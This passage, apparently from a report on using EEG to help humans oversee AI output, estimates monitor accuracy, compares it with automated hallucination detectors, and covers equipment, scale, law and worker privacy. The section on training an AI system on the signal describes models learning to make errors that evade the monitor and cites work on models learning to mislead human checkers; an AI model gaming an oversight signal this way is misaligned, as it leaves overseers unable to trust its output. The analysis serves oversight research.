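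7. **Report recognition with accuracy.** Give each reader's *r* next to the classifier's AUC, recall on recognised errors and false-alarm rate, and state how many errors the figure rests on. A reader who recognises 35 of 50 errors has an *r* of 0.70, but the 95% margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way. With 200 errors, the margin shrinks to about 6 points.

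## Working out the accuracy of the whole procedure

The best scores in the Tsinghua experiment measure how well EEG separates errors that readers recognised from true sentences that they accepted. An overseer cannot tell in advance which sentences the reader has judged correctly, so the monitor has to classify every sentence, and its accuracy also depends on the errors the reader misses and the true sentences the reader rejects.

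Zhu and colleagues do not report accuracy for this complete set of sentences, so the whole-procedure figures below are rough estimates based on the other figures they report.

### From selected sentences to all sentences

Readers recognised about 88% of the false sentences, and the attention model flagged 93% of these recognised errors for known readers and 74% for new ones. If it never flags a missed error, its recall for all errors is

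known reader: 0.88 × 0.93 = 0.82

new reader: 0.88 × 0.74 = 0.65

In practice, the model would flag some errors that the reader missed by chance, at about the same rate as it flags true sentences that the reader accepted. If the scores follow two bell curves of equal width, that rate is about 13% for known readers and 1% for new ones. Recall then rises to 83% for known readers and stays at 65% for new ones.

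False alarms are harder to estimate. Readers wrongly rejected about 20% of the true sentences, and the published scores leave these sentences out. If the classifier detects the reader's judgement, it will flag them as often as it flags recognised errors. For a known reader, the false-alarm rate is then

0.80 × 0.13 + 0.20 × 0.93 = 0.29

If the classifier responds only to real mismatches with the photograph, it will treat these sentences like any other true sentences, and the rate will stay at 13%.

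The same reasoning gives the AUC. Take one false and one true sentence at random, and suppose that the classifier follows the reader's judgement. The pair then falls into one of four groups:

| False sentence | True sentence | Share of pairs | Chance that the false sentence scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | Accepted | 0.88 × 0.80 = 0.704 | 0.967 |
| Rejected | Rejected | 0.88 × 0.20 = 0.176 | 0.5 |
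| Accepted | Accepted | 0.12 × 0.80 = 0.096 | 0.5 |
| Accepted | Rejected | 0.12 × 0.20 = 0.024 | 0.033 |

Only the first group counts towards the published AUC of 0.967. Multiplying each share by its chance and adding the results gives 0.82. In general, if *r* is the share of false sentences that the reader rejects, *q* the share of true sentences that the reader rejects, and *A* the AUC on selected sentences, then

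overall AUC = 0.5 + (r − q)(A − 0.5)

The reader's key press gives the same answer as a classifier that reads the judgement perfectly, so *A* = 1 and the formula gives 0.5 + 0.68 × 0.5 = 0.84.

| All sentences (estimates) | Recall | False-alarm rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known reader, EEG follows the judgement | 83% | 29% | 0.82 |
| Known reader, EEG follows real mismatches | 83% | 13% | 0.91 |
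| New reader, EEG follows the judgement | 65% | 16% | 0.83 |
| New reader, EEG follows real mismatches | 65% | 1% | 0.93 |
| Key press alone | 88% | 20% | 0.84 |

Whether EEG does better or worse than the key press therefore depends on how the classifier scores true sentences that the reader rejected. The actual result probably falls between the two cases. A reader who wrongly remembers four birds instead of five perceives a mismatch as clearly as one who remembers correctly, but a reader who rejects a sentence out of vague doubt may produce a weaker response.

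The estimates also vary between readers. Because half the sentences were false, the AUC of the key press equals the share of sentences the reader judged correctly. This share ranges from 0.71 for the weakest participant to 0.93 for the two best. If the classifier detects the reader's judgement, and does so equally well for everyone, the EEG AUC for known readers ranges from 0.69 to 0.90. The choice of reader then affects the AUC far more than any remaining improvement to the classifier.

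Adjusting the threshold wouldn't solve the false-alarm problem. At the best threshold for new readers, the attention model could catch about 94% of the errors that readers recognised and flag 6% of the true sentences they accepted. Recall for all errors would rise from 65% to 83%. But if the classifier follows the reader's judgement, the false-alarm rate would also rise, to 24%, and about four in five false alarms would be true sentences that the reader had wrongly rejected.

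All these estimates use the published scores without adjustment. If the attention model follows the reader's judgement and its AUC for new readers fell from 0.985 to 0.85 on sentences absent from its training data, the overall AUC would be about 0.74.

### The comparison with automated detectors

Zhu and colleagues compared EEG with four automated ways of detecting the same hallucinations. Two use the probabilities that an AI model assigns to the words of a sentence, on the theory that a model is less certain when it makes something up. The third prompts the model again and checks whether its answers agree, and the fourth prompts it to verify the sentence.

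| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| EEG | 0.931 |
| Confidence in individual words | 0.892 |
| Consistency when asked again | 0.881 |
| Perplexity (how improbable the model finds the text) | 0.876 |
| Verification prompt | 0.851 |

The EEG figure may be based on responses averaged over all 27 participants. It matches neither of the attention model's cross-subject AUCs, but it does match, to three decimal places, the model's *recall* for sentences from known readers. The researchers may have entered recall instead of AUC, though the match could be a coincidence.

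They suggest that EEG did better partly because brain signals contain information that a model's outputs and confidence scores lack, but the comparison does not test this.

Even if 0.931 is a genuine AUC, EEG's lead of 0.04 is small. With 60 false and 60 true sentences, an AUC of 0.89 has a standard error of about 0.03, so the lead could easily disappear with different sentences. The comparison also favours EEG if its score leaves out the sentences readers misjudged, as the main results do, because the detectors had to score every sentence. On all sentences, the estimates above give EEG for a known reader an AUC of 0.82 if it follows the reader's judgement, which is below all four detectors, and 0.91 if it follows real mismatches, which is slightly above them.

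### What newer detectors achieve

Automated detectors have improved, but their scores vary widely with the material. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, argue that researchers cannot directly compare scores from different benchmarks, because the benchmarks differ in how they obtain errors, which errors they count, and whether they score words, claims or whole answers. The results below therefore give a range of what is possible and do not rank the detectors.

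The material most like the Tsinghua sentences comes from two other experiments that used the AMBER photographs. *UHP Detection* (Ezzati, Rezaee and colleagues, 2026) tested yes/no answers from Qwen2.5-VL, the model family that produced the Tsinghua sentences. To check an answer, the method has the model judge a statement such as "There is a cat in the image" and its opposite. It repeats this with reworded statements and slightly altered versions of the photograph. A small classifier then detects patterns of inconsistency in these judgments. The method reached an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.58 to 0.76 for twelve existing methods.

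Those existing methods resemble the ones that scored 0.85 to 0.89 on the Tsinghua sentences. Yes/no answers are a different task, but the gap in scores suggests that the hand-picked Tsinghua errors were easier than usual for automated detectors to catch. They were probably easier for the human readers too.

The second experiment used information from the model's attention heads, the components that control which parts of the input influence the next word. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Role-Break in Attention Heads*, measured how much each head drew on the image, the instructions, the user's text and the model's own earlier words. They trained a simple classifier to recognise departures from each head's usual pattern. Across six models, its AUC was 0.94 to 0.99 for yes/no questions about AMBER photographs and 0.82 to 0.97 for words in freely written captions. A much simpler measure,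 the average probability of the model's words, had an AUC of 0.46 to 0.58 on captions, which is close to chance. The attention method requires access to the model's internal workings, so an overseer could not use it with a model available only as an online service.

For text without images, a second AI model often judges the output. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested the language model GPT-6 Sol on five types of hallucination, from false facts to contradictions within an answer. Its balanced accuracy ranged from 77% to 83%. When it compared answers with a source document, it missed only 5.9% of hallucinations but wrongly flagged 28.8% of answers without hallucinations. A much cheaper model, Perplexity Decider, had almost the same balanced accuracy on this task, but it missed 31.5% of hallucinations and wrongly flagged only 3.2% of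 the other answers.

Smaller judges can also do well. In *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026), the best of nine models with 4 to 9 billion parameters reached AUCs of 0.91, 0.86 and 0.79 on three datasets.

A judge can still fail almost completely in a new field. In *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026), GPT models missed 90.7% of hallucinations in replies from mental-health chatbots. High scores can also come from a flawed test. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) describes research showing that several widely used benchmarks include the correct answer in the detector's input, so even a crude text comparison gets a nearly perfect score.

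Detectors that need training do worse on new material, just as EEG classifiers do worse on new readers. Ezzati and colleagues' classifier had an AUC of 0.68 when they trained it on AMBER and tested it on another set of images, compared with 0.79 when they trained and tested it on the second set.

Even if EEG is less accurate than an automated judge, it could help by catching errors the judge misses. Suppose a judge catches 68% of errors and a new reader's EEG catches 65%. If their misses are independent, together they catch about 89% (0.68 + 0.32 × 0.65). If EEG catches only errors that the judge also catches, adding it gains nothing. Independence is an optimistic assumption, because the judge and the reader may both miss a plausible error. To measure the actual gain, researchers would have to test EEG, the key press and a strong current judge on the same new sentences, including those the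 reader misjudges, and count how many of the judge's misses EEG catches at the same overall false-alarm rate.

### How many flags are right

Half the sentences in the Tsinghua experiment were false. When errors are rarer, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct flags, because there are so many true sentences to flag by mistake.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 sentences are false, and that a monitor has a recall of 65% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. It flags 32.5 false sentences and 95 true ones on average. The share of flags that are right is then

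32.5 / (32.5 + 95) = 0.25

The overseer has to check about 128 sentences to find 32 or 33 errors, and about 17 errors remain among the 872 unflagged sentences. The monitor is still useful, because the error rate falls from 5% in the whole text to 2% in the unflagged part.

| Share of sentences that are false | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 87% |
| 20% | 62% |
| 5% | 25% |
| 1% | 6% |

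If 5% of sentences are false, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 3.4% for half the flags to be right. The two Tsinghua estimates for new readers are on either side of that figure. If EEG follows the reader's judgement, the false-alarm rate is 16%, and only about 18% of the flags are right. If it follows real mismatches, the rate is 1%, and about 77% are right.

These calculations assume that readers behave the same way no matter how rare errors are. Readers who seldom find an error may become less suspicious, which would reduce false alarms but also the share of errors they recognise. The 20% rate of wrong rejections may also be unusually high because participants relied on their memory of a photograph. A reader who can look back at the source would probably reject fewer true sentences.

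The same calculation applies to automated detectors. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), classifiers trained on a model's internal signals reached an AUC of about 0.9, but at a false-alarm rate of 10% they caught only about two-thirds of the invented names and other entities. That is close to the performance in the example above.

*HalluPeer* (2026) reports results at a realistic error rate. Annotators found hallucinations in only 20 of 1,161 genuine scientific peer reviews. A version of the model Qwen3-32B, trained for the task, flagged all 20, but its false-alarm rate was 22.1%. A person would have to check 272 flagged reviews, of which only 7% contained a hallucination. Claude Opus 4.7 found 17 of the 20 with a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, or three to four false flags. For most purposes, missing three reviews is acceptable if it saves about 250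 checks. An EEG monitor would have to compete with detectors like Claude.

### What EEG could add to a key press

Answering with a key press takes the reader little effort, needs no training data and gives a clear result. EEG is worth using only if it adds information that the reader's answer doesn't provide.

**Graded doubt.** A key press gives one of two answers, while a classifier gives a score. An overseer could use both, placing every sentence the reader rejected above every sentence the reader accepted, then ordering each group by its EEG score. The combined AUC is

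0.704 + 0.176 × B₁ + 0.096 × B₂

where B₁ is the AUC of the EEG score among rejected sentences, and B₂ is its AUC among accepted ones. If both are 0.5, the result is the key press's own 0.84. For new readers, Zhu and colleagues found a sentence-level AUC of at most 0.57 between missed errors and accepted true sentences, which would add less than 0.01. The larger opportunity is B₁, because readers rejected about 12 true sentences each. If B₁ were 0.7, the combined AUC would be about 0.88. Nobody has published a value for B₁.

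A reader's confidence rating could provide the same information as EEG without electrodes. To test this, researchers could ask readers for both an answer and a confidence rating, then check whether adding the EEG score improves the ranking of sentences for new readers and new texts.

The Tsinghua participants gave one answer per sentence, so their key presses did not show which word was wrong, but EEG might. Suppose a sentence has ten words, one of them false, and the EEG scores for true and false words follow bell curves of equal width. At the word-level AUC of 0.94 for known readers, the false word would have the highest score about 73% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. At the AUC of 0.86 for new readers, it would have the highest score about 52% of the time.

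The real figures could be lower. The published comparison apparently takes its correct words from sentences that readers accepted, so it doesn't test whether the classifier can distinguish a false word from the correct words around it. The reader may still be reacting to the false word when the next one appears, and the classifier may flag both.

The obvious alternative to EEG is to let readers click on the word they think is wrong. A fair test would compare the location predicted from EEG with the one clicked, using the same definition of a correct location for both, because the definition can greatly change the score. In an example from Belikova and Rykov, the same predicted location scores anywhere from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the benchmark marks characters, words, entities or sentences.

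A ten-word sentence in the Tsinghua study lasts 7.5 seconds, and participants answered only after it had ended. If the fourth word is false, the P600 window closes three seconds after the sentence begins, so a classifier could flag the error about 4.5 seconds before the earliest possible key press.

Most of that lead comes from requiring participants to wait. It also depends on flagging single words, and even the best model, the attention model, caught only 66% of the false words that known readers recognised. That model processes the responses to a whole sentence together, so it might do worse if it had to decide before the sentence ended. A proper test would let readers press a key as soon as they notice an error, and compare their delay with that of the EEG system, including its processing time, at equal recall and false-alarm rates.

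An automated judge may be faster than both because it can check the text before anyone reads it. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, GPT-6 Sol took about two seconds per answer, and the cheaper models took 0.2 to 0.6 seconds.

EEG could in principle collect feedback without disturbing ordinary reading, as pressing a key after every sentence would. The Tsinghua experiment gives no direct evidence that this works, because participants knew they would have to judge every sentence. In the Harry Potter experiments, false endings did not produce a larger late wave in students who read only for comprehension, which is a reason for caution.

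To test this advantage, researchers could divide readers into three groups. The first would read AI text for some other purpose with EEG alone, the second would press a key only when they notice an error, and the third would judge every sentence. The researchers would compare errors caught per hour, false alarms, reading speed and comprehension. The comparison with the second group is the important one because, if errors are rare, its readers would seldom press the key, and EEG would have little interruption to remove.

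## Using neural monitoring in oversight: equipment, speed, scale and law

The experiments on false sentences lasted a few hours at most, with researchers on hand to fit the EEG cap and set the reading pace. A reviewer who wore EEG electrodes while reading AI-written reports for eight hours a day would lose time setting up the equipment, read more slowly than usual and gradually tire. Her employer would also hold recordings that reveal more about her than which sentences she doubted.

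### Fitting the electrodes

A reviewer has to wear an electrode cap before EEG monitoring can begin, and laboratory systems usually need conductive gel between each electrode and the skin. Zhu and colleagues spent half an hour per participant fitting their 64-electrode cap and giving instructions. Hayes and Magne (2024) report in *Exploring the Utility of the Muse Headset for Capturing the N400* that a new research-grade system costs from about $10,000 to more than $80,000.

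Dry electrodes touch the skin without gel. *Benchmarking the utility of dry-electrode electroencephalography for clinical trials* (Paillard, Bomatter and colleagues, 2025) compared three dry headsets with a standard gel system. Trained technicians fitted all four devices on 32 healthy people on two separate days. In one task, participants counted odd tones in a stream of ordinary ones, and a classifier used the EEG to tell the two kinds apart.

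| Device | Set-up (min) | Clean-up (min) | Comfort (0–10) | AUC near the P300 peak | AUC, 300–600 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with gel | 23.6 | 16.6 | 8.2 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| DSI-24, dry | 11.0 | 3.6 | 7.9 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Quick-20r, dry | 17.4 | 4.2 | 6.0 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| zEEG, dry | 15.5 | 3.8 | 4.9 | 0.69 | 0.61 |

The fastest dry headset saved about 26 minutes per session compared with the gel system, though the gel system's 11 extra electrodes added to its set-up time. In *Quantitative assessment of signal quality and usability of EEG and EMG recordings*, gel electrodes took less time to fit than dry or microneedle ones, but their total time was the longest because it included washing and drying the hair.

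All the devices did equally well near the P300 peak, but they differed in the later window, which matters more for detecting a false word. In recordings of people at rest, the dry headsets also agreed poorly below 6 Hz with the gel recordings and with their own recordings from the other day. The N400 and P600 are slow waves, so much of their signal lies in this range. The dry headsets captured the P300 well although it is slow too, and Paillard and colleagues suggest this is because the response to a tone is large and regular and they averaged over trials. The response to one false word in a report has neither advantage. Jaw clenching and head movements also disturbed the dry recordings more, so a reviewer who drinks coffee or talks to a colleague would lose more data with a dry headset.

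In *A generic error-related potential classifier based on simulated subjects*, Xavier Fidêncio, Klaes and Iossifidis (2024) used both dry and gel electrodes to record seven people's responses to wrong actions. The participants steered a snake in a computer game, and the snake turned the wrong way after 20% of their commands. Classifiers trained on each person's own recordings detected error-related potentials (ErrPs) with a balanced accuracy of 78.8% with dry electrodes and 82.3% with gel. With so few people, the gap is uncertain. Everyone also wore the dry system first, because gel would have left their hair wet, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison.

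These figures are typical of laboratory work. *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* (Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy, 2026) reviewed 13 studies, all conducted in laboratories, and found average detection accuracies between 54% and 87.2%.

### Headbands and earpieces

A headband would be easier to wear at work. Hayes and Magne tested the Muse 2, a consumer headband with four recording electrodes, on 37 students who judged whether pairs of words were related. The session took about ten minutes, including set-up. Unrelated words evoked a larger N400, by an average of 1.13 microvolts at one electrode above the right eye.

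That result shows that a cheap headband can record the N400 effect in a group, but not that it can detect a false word. Hayes and Magne calculated that they needed 24 to 27 usable trials of each kind to measure a person's average response with acceptable reliability, and seven participants did not have enough. A reviewer reads each sentence once, so a monitor would have to judge each word from a single trial.

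Other new devices have passed easier tests:

- *Design and validation of a modular smart headband with embroidered electrodes* reports a P300 to odd tones with timing comparable to that of a commercial cap.
- *Validation of portable, semi-dry electrode-based electroencephalography device* found no significant difference in P300 signal or noise levels between a headband and a gel system.
- Pan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Benchmarking of a Dry Electrode EEG Prototype*, recorded 19 people with dry and gel electrodes at the same time. Classifiers identified which of three flickering patterns a person was watching with 80.1% accuracy from the dry electrodes and 81.1% from the gel ones.

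A flickering pattern produces a brain rhythm that lasts for several seconds, so the classifier gets much more data than it would from the response to a single word. Pan and colleagues' device, designed partly for monitoring sleep, has eight electrodes. None of them lies on the midline of the head, where researchers commonly measure the N400, P600 and ErrP.

Earpieces are the least conspicuous option and probably the least suitable for detecting errors. *In-ear electroencephalography* (Haria, Harris et al., 2026) reviewed 24 studies and found that most devices record from one to three channels, mainly near the temporal lobe. The signal is weaker than on the scalp, and speaking or moving the jaw can disturb it. The most developed uses, such as sleep monitoring, rely on patterns that last much longer than the response to a word. Some researchers have improved ERP recordings by placing more electrodes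 around the ear.

No published study appears to have measured how accurately a dry headset, headband or earpiece detects false statements in AI text, so the Tsinghua accuracy figures apply only to the kind of cap that takes longest to fit.

### The cost of reading one word at a time

Once the cap is working, the reviewer reads 80 words a minute at the Tsinghua pace of one word every 750 ms, so a 1,000-word answer takes 12.5 minutes. Adults normally read English non-fiction silently at about 238 words a minute, according to Marc Brysbaert's 2019 review of reading-speed studies. At that pace, the same answer takes just over four minutes. *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots* used a slower display than Tsinghua's, with 860 ms for a four-letter word and 1.5 seconds for the last word of each sentence.

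The next table combines these times for an eight-hour day. It assumes 11 minutes for calibration, as estimated earlier, and three minutes' rest after every 12 minutes of reading, the schedule Zhang and colleagues used in their image experiment.

| | Gel cap | Fastest dry headset | No EEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up, calibration and clean-up | 52 min | 26 min | 0 min |
| Reading time after rests | 342 min | 363 min | 384 min |
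| Reading pace (words per minute) | 80 | 80 | 238 |
| Words read | 27,400 | 29,100 | 91,400 |

Replacing the gel cap with a dry headset increases the number of words read in a day by only 6%. Reading at a normal pace with the dry headset would triple the number, to about 86,000. Presenting or tracking the words faster would therefore help far more than using a cap that takes less time to set up.

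The table also leaves out the time needed to check flags. In the earlier example (5% of sentences false, 65% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate), a 1,000-word answer of 100 sentences produces about 13 flags. If each flag takes a minute to check, checking them all takes as long as reading the answer.

### Linking EEG to eye movements

To let the reviewer read normally, the system must know when she reads each word. An eye tracker can supply this information. In reading, the eyes jump from place to place and pause on most words for about a quarter of a second. These pauses are called fixations. The system works in four steps:

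1. The tracker records where the eyes point, several hundred times a second.
2. Software finds the start of each fixation and matches its position to a word on the screen.
3. A shared clock marks that moment in the EEG.
4. The classifier analyses the EEG after the mark, as it would after a word flashed on the screen.

In 2011, Dimigen, Sommer and colleagues used this method while people read whole sentences at their own pace. They found the usual larger N400 after less predictable words, so the method can detect differences in meaning during natural reading, at least in averages.

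The main difficulty is overlap. A response to a word lasts about 800 ms, but at 238 words a minute a new word arrives about every 250 ms. Three or four responses are therefore under way at any moment, and the electrodes record their sum:

y(t) = Σ r_k(t − t_k) + n(t)

Here t_k is the moment when the eyes reach word *k*, r_k is the brain's response to that word, and *n* is noise. Suppose the reviewer reads the false word "ball". The voltage 600 ms later includes the P600 to "ball", the response to the next word, which the eyes reached 350 ms earlier, and the response to the word after that, which they reached 100 ms earlier. If the P600 adds 2 microvolts and the next word's N400 subtracts 3, the sum is −1 microvolt before the third word's response is added, so the positive voltage that would have indicated the error is no longer visible.

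Researchers can separate the overlapping responses with regression. Fixations vary in length, so the next word's N400 sometimes falls earlier and sometimes later relative to "ball". Over hundreds of fixations, only one set of average response shapes fits all these combinations well. The software can then subtract the neighbouring words' average responses. The actual responses vary around these averages, so the result for a single reading is noisier than a recording made at the slow pace.

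Natural reading causes other difficulties. Each eye movement produces voltages just before the brain response the classifier needs. Readers often take in part of the next word before looking at it, so the response may begin before the fixation. They also skip many short words, which leaves the analysis of those words without a fixation to start from. The skipped words include "no" and "not", which can turn a true sentence into a false one.

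Eye tracking also fails for some people. *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots* recorded eye movements during its simulated conversation and excluded four of its 18 participants because their eye-tracking data were too noisy.

A developer who combines the two methods should also test the eye tracker alone, because the anomalies that people detected in Bohan's experiments severely disrupted their eye movements.

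### Attention over a working day

By the afternoon, the reviewer's brain may respond less strongly to errors. Achanccaray and colleagues describe an experiment in which people helped a robot through a large virtual maze, and the robot went the wrong way on 30% of trials. Some participants grew bored in the second half, and their ErrPs shrank. In another experiment, people controlled a robot arm while doing mental arithmetic, and harder arithmetic also reduced the ErrP. In one day, a reviewer may read routine reports that bore her and technical ones that take all her attention.

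A smaller response does more harm when the threshold stays fixed. On the earlier bell-curve estimate, the best threshold for single words catches 78% of the errors that a new reader recognises. If the gap between the average responses to false and sound words shrinks by 30% during the day, the same threshold catches only 62%, with no change in the false-alarm rate. The developer would see fewer flags and could mistake the reviewer's tiredness for an improvement in the AI system.

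Electrode gel also dries gradually during long recordings and conducts less well, as Pan and colleagues point out. In Paillard and colleagues' experiment, comfort ratings fell over the session. Even within one session, the classifiers in *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots* were less accurate on data held back from calibration. The 66% average for factual errors comes from cross-validation on the calibration data, so it overstates accuracy on new sentences.

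A developer could detect the decline by planting errors. An 80% chance of detecting a fall in recall from 78% to 62% requires about 60 planted errors that the reviewer recognises. These could be spread over the day's roughly 2,700 sentences, but the developer would then get the result only at the end of the day. An hourly check would need so many planted errors that the reviewer would start to expect them.

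The brain's response to an error depends partly on how unexpected the error is. If the AI system repeatedly gets the same product name wrong, the reviewer may stop being surprised by it. The N400 to a word also shrinks when the word is repeated. Repetition can also make false statements seem truer (the illusory truth effect), so the reviewer may eventually stop recognising the error.

Rare errors may instead be easier to detect because they are more surprising. Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues also recorded 13 people playing a version of the snake game in which only 5% of moves were wrong. A classifier trained on the other participants had a balanced accuracy of 77.9%, compared with 72.6% for the gel-electrode recordings from the game with 20% errors. The lower error rate is only one possible explanation, because the second game used a different method of control and mostly a different set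 of recordings. An experiment that varies the error rate for the same readers over several full days would show whether surprise or boredom matters more.

### More output than people can read

Even an alert reviewer with a perfect classifier could read only a tiny share of what AI agents produce. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were running at once on one of its internal platforms. If each wrote only 1,000 words an hour, they would produce 30 million words an hour. Reading all of it would take 6,250 people working without breaks at the Tsinghua pace, or 2,100 at a normal pace.

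Much of an agent's work also consists of actions, code and messages to other programs. A person would need to understand what the agent was trying to do before a wrong step could surprise them. In most of the robot studies that Achanccaray and colleagues reviewed, the researchers programmed the robot to make an obvious mistake, such as stopping suddenly or turning in the wrong direction.

A small sample could still help to estimate how often the AI system makes errors. The share of sentences that the monitor flags is not itself the error rate, because it includes false alarms and leaves out missed errors. If the developer knows the monitor's recall and false-alarm rate, they can correct for both:

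error rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

If a monitor flags 65% of the sentences that contain errors, 10% of those that don't, and 12.75% of all sentences, then the error rate is (0.1275 − 0.10) / (0.65 − 0.10) = 5%.

The correction magnifies chance variation. With 1,000 monitored sentences, the 95% margin of error is about ±3.8 percentage points, compared with ±1.4 points if specialists checked the same sentences without mistakes. Specialists would need to check only about 130 sentences to match the monitor's precision. Reading 1,000 ten-word sentences at 80 words a minute takes just over two hours, and so does checking 130 sentences at a minute each. Neural monitoring would therefore save time on this task only if careful checking took longer than a minute per sentence, or if the reviewer had to read the text anyway. This comparison favours the monitor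 because it leaves out uncertainty in the monitor's recall and false-alarm rate, both of which can change during the day.

The developer could choose the sample more carefully by selecting sentences that an automated judge rates with low confidence, or on which two judges disagree. People could then read those sentences while wearing electrodes. This would focus limited reading time on the sentences that most need a second opinion. It would miss errors that all the judges rate as correct with high confidence, so the sample should also include some sentences chosen at random.

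Recordings from a few people could also train software that then works without them. Zhuang and colleagues trained a network to predict drivers' brain responses from pictures of the road. A similar network could learn which sentences tend to evoke error responses, then check millions of others. It would miss the kinds of errors its readers missed, and a network trained on specialists' corrections might do better for the same money.

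### Training an AI system on the signal

Developers may also want to use the brain signal to improve the AI system. Robotics researchers already use ErrPs as rewards, and *Hybrid brain-computer interface using error-related potential and reinforcement learning* does the same for software that learns to interpret imagined movements. Training a language model this way would penalise only the errors that readers notice, so the model could increase its reward either by making fewer errors or by making them harder to notice.

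Suppose readers recognise 90% of obvious errors and 30% of subtle ones, and the classifier flags 74% of the errors readers recognise and 1% of those readers miss. It would then flag about 67% of obvious errors and 23% of subtle ones.

| Per 1,000 sentences | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | All errors | Errors flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25 | 25 | 50 | 22 |
| After training | 0 | 50 | 50 | 11 |

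The monitor flags half as many errors although the model makes as many as before, and the model's errors are now more likely to mislead people. This can happen without the model planning any deception, because training reinforces whatever the monitor doesn't flag.

No published experiment appears to have shown this effect in a language model trained on brain responses, but researchers have shown something close to it with ordinary human feedback. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained models on human-style approval and gave people a few minutes to check the answers. Training raised the rate at which people accepted wrong answers by 24 percentage points on a reading-comprehension task and 18 on a programming task, but did not make the models better at either task.

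When the classifier detects ErrPs poorly, a system that learns from them learns something other than what the person wants. Achanccaray and colleagues describe a robot arm that learned the meaning of people's gestures, with ErrPs as its reward. The more accurately the classifier detected the ErrPs, the better the arm learned, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97.

Penalising AI output based on brain responses may be riskier than penalising it based on explicit ratings. A rater can look up a fact before marking an answer as wrong, but a brain response within a second of reading leaves no time to check. However, the brain signal may catch doubts that a rater doesn't bother to report. Nobody seems to have tested which of these matters more.

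A developer can reduce the risk by keeping some readers' recordings out of training and using them only for evaluation. But those readers probably miss the same subtle errors, so specialists also need to check a random sample of unflagged sentences against reliable sources. If the share of errors in these samples rises while the number of flags falls, the model is learning to make errors that readers miss. The same check is necessary when a developer doesn't train on the recordings but releases whichever version of a model gets the fewest flags, since that choice also favours errors that readers miss.

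### What the law allows at work

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited employers from using AI systems to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data. Biometric data includes data about a person's physiological characteristics, so the definition probably covers systems that use EEG.

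The Act's introductory text counts surprise and satisfaction as emotions, but not physical states such as pain and fatigue. An employer who used EEG to detect whether the reviewer was satisfied with an AI system's output would therefore probably break the law. An error monitor is harder to classify. Its developer could argue that it detects a judgement about a sentence, not an emotion, but that argument would be weak if the developer described it as a detector of surprise.

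The safety exception would rarely apply, because the European Commission's 2025 guidelines limit it to protecting life and health. Monitoring the supervisor of an industrial robot might qualify, but monitoring someone to catch mistakes in insurance reports would not.

Once the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems apply, developers will have to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, avoid relying on them too much, and override or stop them. EEG could support this oversight but wouldn't satisfy the requirement by itself, because the reviewer also needs the competence, time and authority to act on what she notices. If her employer used the recordings to evaluate her work, the EEG monitor could itself count as high-risk, because the Act puts systems for monitoring and evaluating workers in that category.

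Under EU data protection law, consent must be freely given, and European regulators doubt that employees can usually refuse their employer without fearing the consequences. A signed consent form may therefore not make recording their brain signals lawful.

In the United States, the rules depend on the state. Colorado and California passed laws on neural data in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025. Their protection at work is uneven:

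| State | Main rule on neural data | Effect for employees |
|---|---|---|
| California | Counts as sensitive personal information; people can limit some uses | Covers employees of businesses large enough to fall under the state's privacy law |
| Colorado | Counts as sensitive data when used for identification; requires consent | Privacy law excludes people acting as employees |
| Connecticut | Counts as sensitive data; requires consent | Privacy law excludes people acting as employees |
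| Montana | Added to the state's genetic privacy law, with consent requirements | Aimed mainly at companies that offer services to consumers |

In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a *Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology*. It warns against using neurotechnology to monitor employees' productivity or build profiles of them, and calls for explicit consent and transparency. The recommendation does not bind companies, and governments decide how to implement it.

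### What else the recordings reveal

An employer can use the error signal alone to calculate how many errors planted in the AI output a reviewer recognises. A developer needs that figure to interpret the flags, but a manager could use it to rank staff or decide whom to dismiss.

Raw EEG contains much more than error signals. Haria and colleagues review studies that used in-ear EEG to estimate mental workload, fatigue and emotional state, and to detect epileptic seizures. *Technical system of electroencephalography-based brain–computer interface* describes dry earpieces that detected drowsiness with 93.3% accuracy in people they had not been trained on. That is more accurate than most error detectors, so an employer that bought a system to monitor AI might find it more useful for monitoring its staff.

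Recordings made while someone reads also reveal responses to particular topics, as the Brandenburg test with morally charged words showed. An employer could learn which topics affect a reviewer but not what she thinks about them, and might guess wrongly. Deleting her name would offer limited protection, because EEG differs enough between people for a classifier to recognise someone from earlier recordings.

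To limit these risks, a company can process the EEG on the headset or a local computer, pass on only the flagged sentences and then delete the recording. It can also withhold each reader's recognition rate from managers and prohibit anyone from running other classifiers on the data. Deleting the recordings makes it harder to investigate mistakes later. A reader could agree to have selected recordings stored for that purpose for a fixed period.

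### Why participation should be voluntary

Compulsory monitoring also has practical drawbacks. Achanccaray and colleagues note that automation can put psychological pressure on workers by monitoring their performance. A reviewer who worries about her score has less attention for the text, and high mental workload weakens the error response. A reviewer who resents the cap can also spoil the recording by clenching her jaw or reading inattentively, and the developer may be unable to tell this from poor electrode contact.

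Participation is voluntary only if the reviewer can do the same job at the same pay without electrodes, for example by pressing a key when she notices an error, and can take the cap off during the day without explaining why. Offering the job without electrodes also avoids excluding people because of their hair, which could happen if the job required a usable EEG signal. Paillard and colleagues tested mainly white participants and warn that hairstyle and hair thickness may affect how well the devices work.

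Voluntary use makes the sample less representative, because people who are comfortable with the technology may also trust AI systems more and check their output less. The company can measure this by giving the same planted errors to volunteers and key-press reviewers.

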